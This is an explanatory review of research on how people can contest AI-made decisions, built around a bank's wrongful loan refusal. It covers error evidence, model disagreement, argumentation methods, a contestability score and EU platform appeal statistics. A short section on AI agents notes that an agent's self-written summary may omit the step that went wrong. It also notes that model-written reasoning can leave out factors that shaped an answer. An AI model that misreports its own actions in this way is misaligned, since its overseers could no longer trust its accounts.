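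The interviewees generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen. Many also asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, since they expected the other side to know more than they did. They mostly saw their own case as something to resolve individually, but thought challenging the system itself was more feasible for a group. They agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes was not their job. A few wanted compensation for the time they would lose to a false accusation.

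The last point is awkward for the whole approach, because every step of contesting the loan decision requires work from the applicant. A bank can reduce that work by stating the salary it used in its first letter, so she doesn't have to request her data to find the error. It can't remove all of the work, since only she knows what she earns.

These findings are at best suggestive for a bank. The accusation was hypothetical, all the interviewees had university degrees, and the researchers say the results may not apply outside public-sector enforcement. Some interviewees also assumed that a public body would be careful with its data and have higher ethical standards than a company, so loan applicants may trust a bank less from the start.

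For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation about the link between explanation and contestation, so the results reflect what specialists think decision subjects need. The experts sorted 40 cards naming ways to explain or contest AI decisions and discussed a French model that predicts welfare fraud. They often treated explanation as a precondition for contesting, but they distinguished explaining how a system works from explaining the norms and reasons behind its decisions. When the Delft interviewees asked for a "why", they were largely asking for the second kind of explanation.

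When the experts sorted the cards, they often put those on transparency or explanation in one clear pile, but usually scattered those on contestability among headings such as appeals, control and auditing. Several were unfamiliar with design research on contestability. This may be partly why organisations find it easier to explain a decision than to provide a way of changing it. When asked what they would advise a welfare recipient whom the model had flagged, one expert replied that "she doesn't stand a chance", because the choice of indicators was biased against people like her. Like the Delft interviewees, the experts saw collective action as the better way to address this kind of fault.

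### Medical diagnosis as a contrast

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, ask what a patient would need in order to contest a diagnosis that an AI system helped to make. They name four things she should be able to contest, and derive 13 items of information from them:

- **Use of her data:** what types of data the system used, and where they came from.
- **Bias:** what data developers trained the system on, who labelled those data, and what tests for bias the system has undergone.
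- **Performance:** how accurate the system is, how testers established this, which indicators mattered most in her case, what the alternative diagnoses are, and what would lead to a reconsideration.
- **Division of labour:** what the AI did, what the health professionals did, and who is responsible.

A clinic doesn't have to give all this to every patient. Ploug and Holm think most patients will be satisfied with their doctor's explanation, so the clinic only has to tell patients that it used AI advice and have the rest ready for anyone who contests the decision. They also argue that these demands don't make a system less accurate. None of them requires a model simple enough for a person to follow each calculation, so a clinic can keep using a complex model.

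Most of the list would transfer to the bank. The data items would expose the wrong salary, and the last performance item resembles the advice that another $5,000 would have been enough. But a doctor is supposed to act in the patient's interest, and if the patient doubts a diagnosis, both of them want to know whether it is right. A bank weighs the applicant's interest against its own. Ploug and Holm suggest that one could reasonably argue for stronger requirements where interests conflict, in which case their list would be necessary but not sufficient for credit decisions. The most obvious gap for the bank is that the 13 items cover only information and include no reviewer or remedy. Alfrink and colleagues included Ploug and Holm's paper among the 19 they reviewed, so the overlap between the two frameworks is not independent support for either.

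### What it costs, and what a designer can reply

Contesting a decision takes time, and an applicant who is buying a house may lose it while she waits. Only contested cases have to wait, and the bank can sort these by type. Comparing a payslip with a recorded salary takes minutes, whereas investigating whether the model undervalues self-employed income may take months. The bank can also talk to the applicant before it refuses her. One Delft interviewee suggested this approach for the rental case, where the city would contact the owner, give its reasons and discuss them before issuing a warning.

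The bank has to pay people to review contested refusals. Suppose it refuses 3,000 people a month, one in ten contests the refusal, and each review takes 40 minutes. That comes to 200 hours a month, or a little more than one full-time reviewer, which a bank can afford. But demand for reviews rises with the number of errors, so a bank that hires for normal months will have too few reviewers when the model malfunctions. Yurrita and colleagues doubt that public agencies can simply move the staff freed by automation into handling disputes. They recommend first improving oversight, so that fewer errors reach people, and then perhaps giving reviewers software to help. They add that an agency might need to stop using the system if people still cannot get a proper hearing.

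Designers worry about two kinds of gaming. Applicants who know what the model rewards may adjust their answers to suit it, and people with no real case may contest anyway to delay an unwelcome outcome. An expert in the study by Schmude and colleagues warned that an agency that let people contest decisions properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation". Most of what this applicant needs to know is useless for gaming. Seeing the salary on file, for example, doesn't show her how to fool the model. Secrecy also has a drawback, because people without any control adapt their behaviour to whatever they imagine the algorithm rewards, as another expert observed. To limit hopeless challenges, the bank can ask for some evidence or a specific objection before it starts a full review. It shouldn't ask for much, or it will also shut out people with good cases.

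Similarly, trade secrets matter less than they might seem to, because her own data are not the bank's secret. If a dispute is about the model itself, Alfrink and colleagues suggest disclosing it to a trusted third party that inspects it on her behalf, possibly inside a secure computing environment. Another option is a tool that lets people change the inputs and see how the output changes without seeing the rules. A third is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The bank might use one to prove that it applied the same model to everyone, though this would not show that the model was any good.

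Some decisions happen too fast for anyone to challenge them before they take effect. Alfrink and colleagues assume that a person has time to intervene, and say that their framework probably doesn't cover cases such as shared control of a self-driving car. Designers can still let people contest such decisions before or after the event. People can dispute the rules while developers are writing them, an automatic safeguard can block some actions, and a remedy can follow. This works well for an instant online loan refusal, which need not be final, but badly for a car crash.

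Alfrink and colleagues also warn that designers may use dispute procedures as cover for negligence. They propose requiring the organisation to account for every decision that led to a dispute. A bank that launched its model without checking how clerks enter salaries would then have to say so.

### When the thing contested is a chain of actions

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, choosing each based on the last and using tools such as databases, email and other software. Suppose the bank uses an agent to handle loan applications. The agent misreads the $42,000 on an applicant's payslip as $32,000. It then requests her credit history, sends everything to the scoring model, refuses the loan, emails her, and cancels her appointment with a mortgage adviser. Every step after the first was correct given what came before. If she contests the refusal, the bank may check the scoring model,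 find nothing wrong and uphold the refusal.

Dignum and colleagues build an appeal around an input, the algorithm that processed it and the output, and a person can challenge any of the three. This also works for a chain of steps if the bank records all three at every step, because the output of one step becomes the input of the next. An action log would therefore record what the agent received and from where, which tool it called, what the tool returned, what the agent did next, and whose permission it was acting on. Her payslip helps her only if the refusal depended on the misread figure, and the log would show whether it did.

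The stored inputs, model version and threshold are usually enough to reproduce a conventional scoring model's result, but they may not be enough for an agent's. Many agents run on language models, which can respond differently to the same input, so a rerun might read the payslip correctly and hide the original mistake. The bank therefore has to store a log of what the agent did. The surrounding software should write this log, since an agent's own summary may leave out the step that went wrong. The Delft interviewees were impatient with even a short list of numbers, so few applicants would probably want to read hundreds of log entries. A brief account of the steps that changed the outcome would probably serve them better, with the full log available to the reviewer.

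An approval point is a place where the agent must stop until a person agrees to its next action. It only helps if that person can see the source material. An officer who sees only "salary $32,000, below threshold, refuse?" will click yes, but might notice that the figure is wrong if the payslip is next to it. If the bank demands approval for every step, officers will soon click through without looking, so it makes sense to reserve approval for actions that affect the applicant and are hard to undo. The approver can also be someone outside the bank, such as the applicant. If the agent had been required to show her the salary it had read before using it, she could have corrected the error before there was any refusal to contest.

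A wrong decision can still be corrected if the actions that follow from it are reversible. The bank could have the agent wait a few days before reporting a refusal to a credit agency, or suspend the appointment with the adviser instead of cancelling it. Reversing the refusal alone would not restore the appointment, so the log must record which later actions relied on the wrong salary. Some effects cannot be reversed. For example, the applicant may have lost a house to another buyer while they had no loan. The bank can only compensate the applicant for such effects, so approval beforehand matters most in these cases.

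A chain of actions may also run through several companies, with one supplying the language model, another the agent software and a third the credit data. One person interviewed by Yurrita and colleagues discussed a similar case, a city that outsources its system to a contractor, and thought the city should answer to citizens because they cannot know who built what. By the same reasoning, the applicant should be able to bring her whole complaint to the bank. But the bank can trace the error only if its suppliers keep logs and share them, so it needs to require this in their contracts before the agent handles its first application.

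## What evidence can show that a particular decision was wrong?

A reviewer who reopens the refused application has to decide whether the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues give two formal standards for this, both based on the bank's own aims. A decision is normatively correct if it fits the fact the bank cares about, so refusing the applicant is normatively correct only if she would have defaulted. A decision is epistemically correct if it fits the true probability of repayment among people with her features. If the bank lends to anyone whose probability of repayment is above 80 per cent, and 85 per cent of people with her features repay, approving her is epistemically correct even if she later defaults.

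The bank should approve her if p(x) > τ, where x stands for her true features, p(x) for the true probability of repayment given those features, and τ for the threshold. The bank actually approves her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the data it has on file and p̂ is its model's estimate. So a refusal can be epistemically wrong because of the data or because of the model.

Freiesleben and colleagues sort the possible errors into four levels. An applicant who can establish an error at a higher level has stronger grounds for getting the decision overturned.

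| Level | What has gone wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model never saw |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank refused someone whose true features warranted approval | Wrong data on file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about somebody similar to her | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
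| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for somebody similar, perhaps without affecting any decision | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

If the data on file are correct, an epistemically wrong decision is also wrong at both of the levels below. The reverse does not hold, and the usual tools for explaining models can show errors only at those two lower levels.

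### What an explanation of the model can prove

Explanations sometimes make a model look absurd, which can seem to give the applicant grounds to contest its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues trace this idea to Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas and examine it for three popular methods.

If a counterfactual explanation shows that a tiny change would have altered the decision, the decision conflicts with the rule of thumb that very similar people should be treated the same. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of a loan applicant's file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights indicate which features push the applicant's score up or down, and they can conflict with a rule such as "a higher income should not hurt". Anchors searches for a short condition that nearly always leads to the same decision,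 even when the rest of the file is altered. That condition may conflict with someone's view of what is a sufficient reason to lend.

To illustrate such conflicts, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that applies a series of simple tests, on a public set of 1,000 German credit records. The tree refused one applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382, even though borrowing more is unlikely to make someone a safer customer. LIME likewise gave the requested amount a positive weight.

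Suppose the rule of thumb holds here and the two requests deserve the same decision. The model treats them differently, so it must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake could be approving the larger request, in which case the bank should refuse both. The inconsistency alone therefore doesn't show that refusing the applicant was a mistake.

A constructed example shows that a refusal can be correct even when the model would have approved a slightly different applicant. Suppose each applicant has a single feature x between 0 and 1, the true probability of repayment equals x, and the approval threshold is 0.5. The model estimates the probability as 2x for x up to 0.5 and as 2 − 2x above that, so it approves applicants between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.20 but would have approved her at 0.26. The refusal is correct because her true probability of repayment is only 20 per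 cent, and the approval at 0.26 would be the mistake.

LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. Around x = 0.6, the same model's estimate falls when it should rise, so a LIME weight would have the wrong sign. The estimates there are wrong (the model gives 0.9 at x = 0.55), but every decision within 0.1 of x = 0.6 is correct. The theorem for LIME also requires LIME's weighted sum to fit the model closely. In the paper's counterexample for Anchors, a sound rule covers some of the applicant's neighbours but not the applicant. If a sound rule did cover her, she could cite it directly, and the anchor would add little.

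This reasoning depends on the rule of thumb being sound, and some are not. A lender may rightly treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, and a very high income may come from volatile self-employment. The German example is also rather extreme. It uses the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual, and the tree was right about only 68 per cent of test cases, when approving everyone would have been right about 70 per cent. The example therefore illustrates the logic well but doesn't show how often a bank's model behaves like this. Most models make some errors, and an odd explanation is mainly a reason to investigate further.

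### Equally good models that disagree

Developers make some choices in building a model for good reasons and others by convention. A few choices are arbitrary, such as the random seed, the number that starts the random steps in training. A different seed might have produced an equally accurate model that approved the applicant. Researchers call this disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity, and they call a collection of such models a Rashomon set. Freiesleben and colleagues require the models to come from the same building process, so that they share the developers' background knowledge as well as performing about equally well.

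Suppose the bank runs its process 100 times, and 70 of the models refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. One of the two decisions is epistemically correct, though nobody knows which. If she should have been approved, the 70 models that refuse her are wrong. If the bank should refuse her, the other 30 are wrong. Either way, at least 30 per cent of random draws from this process err on this applicant. In general the bound is the smaller of the two shares. (A sample of 100 models only estimates those shares, and the estimate of the bound tends to come out slightly low.)

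The bound does not mean that her refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. The bank's model refuses her, so it is wrong only if approval is correct, and counting models does not show how likely that is. If refusal is correct, all the errors come from the 30 models that the bank didn't use. All the models were trained on the same records, so a gap in those records could lead most of them to the same wrong answer. Even if all 100 refused her, which would make the bound zero, the refusal could still be wrong.

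The theorem also assumes that her recorded features are correct. If her file lists her salary as $32,000 instead of $42,000, all 100 models assess someone who earns $32,000, and their disagreement is evidence about that person's case. The theorem also treats the bank's model as a random draw from the process, and a bank could object to this if it has a good reason to consider its chosen model better than the rest.

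Freiesleben and colleagues count predictive multiplicity, where similarly accurate models disagree about a case, among the kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. It seems a better reason to review a decision than to reverse it. If the bank's models split 70 to 30 against the applicant, the bank can reply that most of them agree with its refusal. If they split 50 to 50, the bank has little support for refusing, but the applicant has equally little support for an approval.

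The reviewer can also use the disagreement among models to decide what sort of review to do. If the models' estimates all lie close to the threshold, some just above and some just below, the applicant is borderline and the bank may lose little by approving her. If some models give her a very high probability and others a very low one, the bank knows little about people like her and should look for more information. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to report the disagreement to each applicant, using models sampled without regard to her features, so that a bank can't pick ones that happen to agree. This would cost a bank a fair amount, because each additional model would have to meet the same standards of fairness and accountability as the one in use.

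### Wrong data and facts the model never saw

The payslip gives the applicant a much simpler case. She can prove that she earns $42,000, and the bank's model approves people like her if they earn at least $37,000. Freiesleben and colleagues show that if the model is correct and the true data would reverse its decision, the original decision was epistemically wrong. Assuming that the model is correct helps the applicant, because the bank would have to cast doubt on a model it uses on everybody else to resist her argument.

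An applicant whose file lists the wrong salary needs to know whether correcting it would change the decision, since some errors don't affect the result. One proposal is what-if access, which would let her submit a limited number of relevant inputs and see the model's output for each. If she enters her correct salary of $42,000 and gets an approval, she knows the error made a difference. But she first needs to see what is on file, because many errors are in data she did not supply, such as a duplicate entry in her credit history or a court record that belongs to another person with the same name. EU law arguably already gives her the right to see this data.

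This argument depends on the model being correct, whereas the argument from multiplicity gives reason to doubt that it is. An applicant can still use both, as litigants often do. She can say that the bank's own model approves her when given the right data, and that if the bank no longer trusts its model, it has no basis for refusing her.

Sometimes the data and the model are both fine, but the model has no input for the fact that matters. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence. In their example, a professor accuses a student of cheating, and the student produces early drafts and a version history. The refused applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid permanent job that starts next month. The refusal would then be incorrect given everything the bank now knows, even though it was correct given the model's inputs.

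The philosophical basis for this is the principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues add a theorem that, with the best possible predictions, extra evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. Their proof works only for a threshold of 50 per cent, at which both kinds of mistake count equally. A bank that lends only when repayment is at least 80 per cent likely in effect treats a default as four times as bad as turning away a good customer. With more evidence, it might make more mistakes but lose less from them overall. There is still a good case for looking at the contract, but no guarantee that looking at more evidence will reduce the number of people banks wrongly refuse.

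A job contract is also harder to act on than a payslip. Nobody can rerun the model with the contract included, so an officer has to judge how much it raises the applicant's chance of repaying, and she has to persuade him. Freiesleben and colleagues think decision makers should be most willing to listen where the model performs poorly or is uncertain about the person. Some refusals will be wrong even though no evidence can show it. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of an applicant who looks certain to default but would later have won the lottery.

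The bank holds nearly all the evidence an applicant could use, except for the payslip and the contract. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) examines 168 litigated disputes over algorithmic decisions, and in 126 of them the main obstacle was that people could not get the evidence. Opacity, meaning that they did not know why the decision had gone against them, was the main obstacle in only 7 per cent. These figures probably understate how often opacity is the main obstacle, because someone who has no idea why a bank refused her is unlikely to sue. But they suggest that people who reach court need more than an explanation.

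### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote also doubt that counterfactuals make decisions contestable, but they see more use in them. They examine several ways a decision can go wrong and argue that a counterfactual's value depends on which one occurred.

Counterfactual evidence is strongest in cases of discrimination. If the bank would have approved an otherwise identical man, the applicant has grounds to demand that it revoke her refusal. She does not have to show that she would have repaid, because her complaint is that the bank relied on her sex, which it may not use. This doesn't contradict the theorems above, which concern only whether the bank correctly judged her chances of repaying.

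Other cases of discrimination need more evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected because of personality tests. A counterfactual could show that he would have got an interview with a better test result. He would still need to show that his illness caused the result and that it had little bearing on the job. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have none.

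A counterfactual helps someone find an error in the data only if it happens to mention the value that is wrong. Huang and Grote imagine a woman, Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has miscalculated her ratio of debt to income. If the bank tells her which ratio would have been low enough, she can work out that hers already is. A counterfactual about her deposit would not reveal the error. The wording also matters. If the bank had told the loan applicant whose salary was wrong in its records that "an income of $37,000" would have been enough, instead of "another $5,000", she would have spotted the mistake. Huang and Grote suggest that the bank ask people to confirm the record it holds on them, which would catch such errors more reliably.

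They also consider a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. His rating would have been lower if he were not vegan. This pattern makes sense for most people, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but this man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. His diagnosis is what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. He might not have thought to mention it without the counterfactual, so an explanation can help someone find evidence that a decision was wrong even when the explanation doesn't prove this by itself.

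Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision. Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem too, although it concerns many explanations of one model, not the many models in a Rashomon set. The decision maker can choose which explanation to send, and has some incentive to choose a harmless one. Sending them all is impractical. Changing one attribute at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a woman from an ethnic minority, and still reject her if only her gender or only her ethnicity were different, yet approve a white man with otherwise the same record. To rule this out, someone has to test every combination of changes. Three protected attributes with one alternative each give seven combinations, and ten give 1,023.

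Huang and Grote would therefore let decision subjects choose their own counterfactuals and test them on the model. This is much like the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues discuss, except that the applicant uses it to look for an error rather than to show that a known error mattered. The number of queries has to be limited, because with enough answers a person could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Since most people would not know how best to use a limited number of queries, Huang and Grote also propose case workers with legal, statistical and domain knowledge to help them. They concede that this would be expensive.

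A bank could sensibly use Huang and Grote's standard of evidence to decide whether to open a review, and the stricter standard of Freiesleben and colleagues to decide whether to reverse the refusal. If it applied the stricter standard before opening a review, it would be asking the applicant for evidence that often only a review can produce.

### Deciding by weighted arguments

The methods so far start with a model that produces a number, and the applicant has to find the mistake behind it. Computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents reasoning as arguments that attack or support one another, instead bases the decision on those arguments. A person contests the decision by attacking one of the arguments or adding another.

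In the quantitative version, every argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before anyone responds to it. A rule then works out its final strength from the arguments for and against it. One common rule is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, set it out in two steps:

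1. Combine all the attackers into one number, 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…, where v₁, v₂ and so on are their strengths. Do the same for the supporters. Two attackers of 0.5 each make 0.75, and a single attacker keeps its own strength.
2. Take the gap g between the two numbers. If the attack is stronger, a base score b falls to b − b × g. If the support is stronger, it rises to b + (1 − b) × g. If they are equal, it stays at b.

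Suppose the argument "approve the loan" starts with a score of 0.5, and the bank approves the loan if the final score is 0.5 or above. The applicant's stable income supports the argument with strength 0.4, and a recorded default attacks it with strength 0.7. The attack is stronger by 0.3, so the score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, and the bank refuses the loan.

The applicant then shows that the default belongs to someone else with the same name. The reviewer adds this as an argument of strength 0.8 against the default. The default's strength falls to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.14, so the support now exceeds it by 0.26. Approval rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.63, and she gets the loan. These strengths are not probabilities, so 0.63 does not mean that she has a 63 per cent chance of repaying.

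Such a calculation is easy to follow. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) shows that under DF-QuAD and several similar rules, giving more weight to a direct attack can never strengthen the argument under attack. Many models lack this property. If the size of a loan counted only as an argument against approval, asking to borrow 38 more could not turn a refusal into an approval.

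The paper's main contribution is a way to work backwards from a desired strength to the weights that would produce it. Each link between arguments has a weight from 0 to 1, which represents how relevant one argument is to the other. The algorithm measures how sensitive the result is to each weight, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. In the loan case, before the applicant mentions the namesake, changing the weights can put the strength of approval anywhere between 0.15 and 0.70. Reducing the weight of the default from 1 to about 0.57 would bring it to 0.5.

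In their first experiment, Yin and colleagues ran the algorithm on random networks of 10 to 100 arguments, 100 of each size. It always reached the target, in under 1.5 seconds on average. This is a test of the mathematics, since the networks were synthetic and the target was always one the theory guarantees is reachable. It doesn't show whether anyone ought to change the weights. Users of a film recommender, one of the paper's examples, can reasonably set the weights to suit their own taste. But a borrower can't ask for a default to count less merely because she would then get the loan. The algorithm can calculate how much less it would have to count, but she still needs a reason, such as the default belonging to a namesake.

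### Who sets the weights, and do the arguments matter?

The outcome in the loan example depends heavily on numbers that somebody chose. If the reviewer had rated the namesake evidence at 0.4 instead of 0.8, the default would have kept a strength of 0.42, approval would have ended at 0.49, and the bank would have refused her again. The two sides would then be arguing about whether her document deserves 0.4 or 0.8 rather than whether she defaulted, and it is unclear how either could prove its number right.

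Researchers increasingly have a language model write the arguments and set the scores. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) uses this approach to check factual claims, and users can dispute an argument's relevance, truth or strength. Dejl and colleagues' system, ArgEval, extends it to choices among several options. They tested it on nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using 360 invented patients and labels from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. ArgEval matched between 44 and 88 per cent of the labels, depending on the language model and the settings. The language models matched 86 to 88 per cent when asked directly. In the simplest version of ArgEval, with one of the two language models, the match fell from 69 to 44 per cent when the model set each treatment's starting score instead of every treatment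 starting at 0.5.

ArgEval lets a correction improve later decisions as well as the one that prompted it. It builds one general set of arguments for each option, then removes those that do not apply to the person being assessed. If a self-employed applicant showed that an argument about unstable income should not apply to people with five years of steady accounts, the bank could change the shared argument, and later applicants would benefit without having to complain. Dejl and colleagues call this global contestability, as opposed to correcting a single case. A bad correction would also affect later applicants, so a bank would want someone to check each change before adopting it.

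Argumentative methods may also be less accurate. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested several methods on six collections of debates, where the task was to predict outcomes such as who won an argument or a Supreme Court case. A language model that answered directly was right 74.4 per cent of the time. The earlier argumentative method, run with the same model, was right 65.7 per cent of the time with one layer of arguments and 64.6 per cent with two. The paper's own method reached 78.4 per cent, partly because it tied the arguments to the actual speakers and scored an argument's validity separately from its relevance.

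Much of that improvement, however, came from the starting score. Han and colleagues replaced the neutral 0.5 with the prediction of another model, which was right 77.0 per cent of the time without any arguments. This raised accuracy from 74.8 to 78.4 per cent. It may be a sensible way to predict who wins a debate, but it would be a poor way to make loan decisions contestable. Suppose an opaque model had started "approve" at 0.2 instead of 0.5. After the applicant disproved the default, approval would reach only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.41. She would have rebutted the only argument against her and still not got the loan, mainly because of a starting score that nobody had explained to her.

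Dejl and colleagues say that their arguments are, by construction, faithful explanations of how the system reached its decision, because a fixed rule calculates the final score from them. They contrast this with the reasoning that language models write out before answering, which can omit factors that affected the answer. Their claim is correct for the step from arguments to decision, but it does not cover the earlier step, in which a language model assigns 0.7 to a default for reasons that remain opaque.

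A bank that kept its existing scoring model and used arguments only to explain the results would not have even this limited guarantee, because the arguments might sound plausible when the refusal depended on something else. With what-if access, the reviewer can partly check this by deleting the default from the applicant's file and running the scoring model again. If the model still refuses her, the default was not enough to explain the refusal, and the bank owes her a better explanation.

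## How is contestability measured, and what do records of appeals show?

A bank could measure how contestable its loan decisions are by scoring its appeal arrangements or by counting what happens to people who appeal. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach. Its Contestability Assessment Score (CAS) runs from 0 to 1, and an organisation calculates it by filling in a questionnaire about its own system.

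### The Contestability Assessment Score

The questionnaire covers eight properties. For each one, the organisation divides the points its system earns by the maximum available and multiplies the result by a fixed weight. The score is the sum of the eight weighted results. Moreira and colleagues illustrate the method with a hospital system that labels chest X-rays as showing disease or no disease and highlights the regions that mattered most to the label.

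| Property | Weight | What earns full marks | X-ray system's points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | A model that is explainable by design | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | End-users can contest, as well as experts | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | Detailed, lasting logs that outsiders can consult | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | Any safeguard at all | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
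| Adaptivity | 0.10 | Regular retraining or data updates in response to feedback | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | An independent external audit | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | Ten features, such as free appeals and clear timelines | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
| Explanation quality | 0.07 | Top ratings from users on ten statements | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | | **0.551** |

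The hospital scores 0.551 out of 1, although its patients have no formal appeal. Clinicians can dispute a result, but nobody tells patients they have a right to do so. Almost half of the score comes from explainability and safeguards.

Even a system that nobody can contest, with zero for both openness and ease of contestation, scores 1 − 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.81 if it earns full marks on the other six properties. Different weights would not help much. Moreira and colleagues allow other weights as long as the order of importance stays the same, with explainability first and ease of contestation in the bottom group. Under any such weights, the eight properties can be split into four pairs, each weighing at least as much as openness and ease together. Those two therefore make up at most a quarter of the total, and a system that nobody can contest can always reach at least 0.75.

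This happens because adding the eight results together lets good logs make up for the lack of an appeal. One remedy would be to give a system zero if it is closed to the people it affects, whatever else it has. Another would be to publish the eight results separately, without a total.

Introducing appeals also raises the score only slightly. In the first improved version of the X-ray system, the hospital creates a formal appeals process, tells patients about their rights and uses feedback to improve the model. The score rises from 0.551 to 0.622. The use of feedback accounts for 0.050 of the increase, and everything to do with appeals accounts for at most 0.021. Openness stays at 1 point, even though patients could presumably now appeal.

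The second improved version scores 0.927, but that total includes the full weight of 0.120 for openness, which again has only 1 point out of 2 and should add 0.060. Either the hospital should have 2 points for openness or the total should be 0.867.

Moreira and colleagues also score a bank's automated loan system, with a larger arithmetic error. The eight contributions add up to 0.513, but the stated total is 0.44. That difference is as large as the hospital's gain from its first set of improvements. The bank also gets full marks for safeguards despite offering no guarantee against retaliation, because the only options are "none" and "present".

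Moreira and colleagues acknowledge some of these weaknesses in general terms. They say the score relies on subjective assessments and may not carry over to every domain, and they suggest letting affected people help choose the weights. They also expect that the framework will need updates as requirements change.

The questionnaire is still useful as a checklist. A bank that answers it honestly might discover that it deletes its logs after a month, or that applicants hear nothing while their appeal is pending. It could answer the questionnaire again a year later to see what has changed. Comparing its total with another bank's would be much less informative, since each bank scores itself. The questionnaire also doesn't cover how many people contested a decision or how many succeeded, although the paper's mathematical definition of contestability includes a success rate.

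### Four numbers about outcomes

Judging whether contesting works requires four figures: the share of decisions that people contest, the time a contest takes, the share of contested decisions that reviewers change (the reversal rate), and the share of all wrong decisions that are corrected through contests. The bank can get the first three from its own files. The fourth matters most to applicants as a group and is the hardest to obtain.

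Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 people and 100 of the refusals are wrong.

| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Reversals | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The reversal rate is 10 out of 19, or 53 per cent, but only 10 per cent of the refusals are wrong, and the appeals process corrects 9 of those 100 errors. The reviewers put right nine of the ten errors that reach them, but the other 90 wrongly refused people never appeal. The bank's records contain only the right-hand column, so an outsider can't learn any of this from them, and might take the reversal rate to mean that the bank gets half its refusals wrong or that its appeals process is generous.

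This is a selection problem, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people who were refused. It can even make the reversal rate fall when appeals become more effective at correcting errors. Suppose the bank starts to advertise appeals in its refusal letters, and 50 wrongly refused and 135 rightly refused people now appeal. If the reviewers are as accurate as before, they reverse 45 decisions in the first group and 15 in the second. The reversal rate falls to 32 per cent, while the share of errors corrected rises from 9 to 45 per cent.

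### Complaints about online platforms

The largest set of records comes from complaints made under the EU's Digital Services Act about platforms' moderation decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them.

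Newer figures are higher. Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which tabulates the platforms' official reports, counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome in the second half of 2025. The platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 per cent of these cases. Google Search handled another 17.8 million complaints without disclosing the outcomes. The reversal rate was 9.6 per cent at YouTube, 46.2 per cent at TikTok and 93.5 per cent at the shopping site SHEIN. These differences probably depend more on what each company removes and who complains than on how careful the company is. Penalties may also affect the rates. YouTube suspended users about 1.5 million times for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded, which could deter some people with good cases.

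The share of decisions that people contest is hard to measure because platforms' counts of their own decisions disagree. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared two official sources for the second half of 2025: a public database to which platforms must submit a record of each decision, and the platforms' own summary reports. Eight large platforms had filed 630 million records in the database. It included 169 million actions that TikTok took on its own initiative under its terms, while TikTok's report included 259 million. TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints in the same period. If all of them were about such actions, users contested about 9 per cent of the actions by the database's count and 6 per cent by the report's.

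TikTok's figures are hard to reconcile in another way. The company reported a precision of 97.6 per cent for its automated moderation, meaning that about 2.4 per cent of the items it flagged had broken no rule. Even on the larger count of 259 million, that implies only about 6.2 million mistakes. Yet TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, and presumably not everyone whose post it wrongly removed complained. The gap may arise because the precision figure covers only automated moderation and some complaints come from people who reported content that TikTok left up. But it's then unclear what either number implies about how often TikTok wrongly removes a post.

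Not all of these decisions involve AI. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok marked 91 per cent of its decisions as fully automated, while X marked nearly all of its own as manual, which they consider implausible given how quickly X made them.

### Outside dispute bodies

Very few users take their dispute on to an outside settlement body. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a known outcome. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5 per cent went against the platform.

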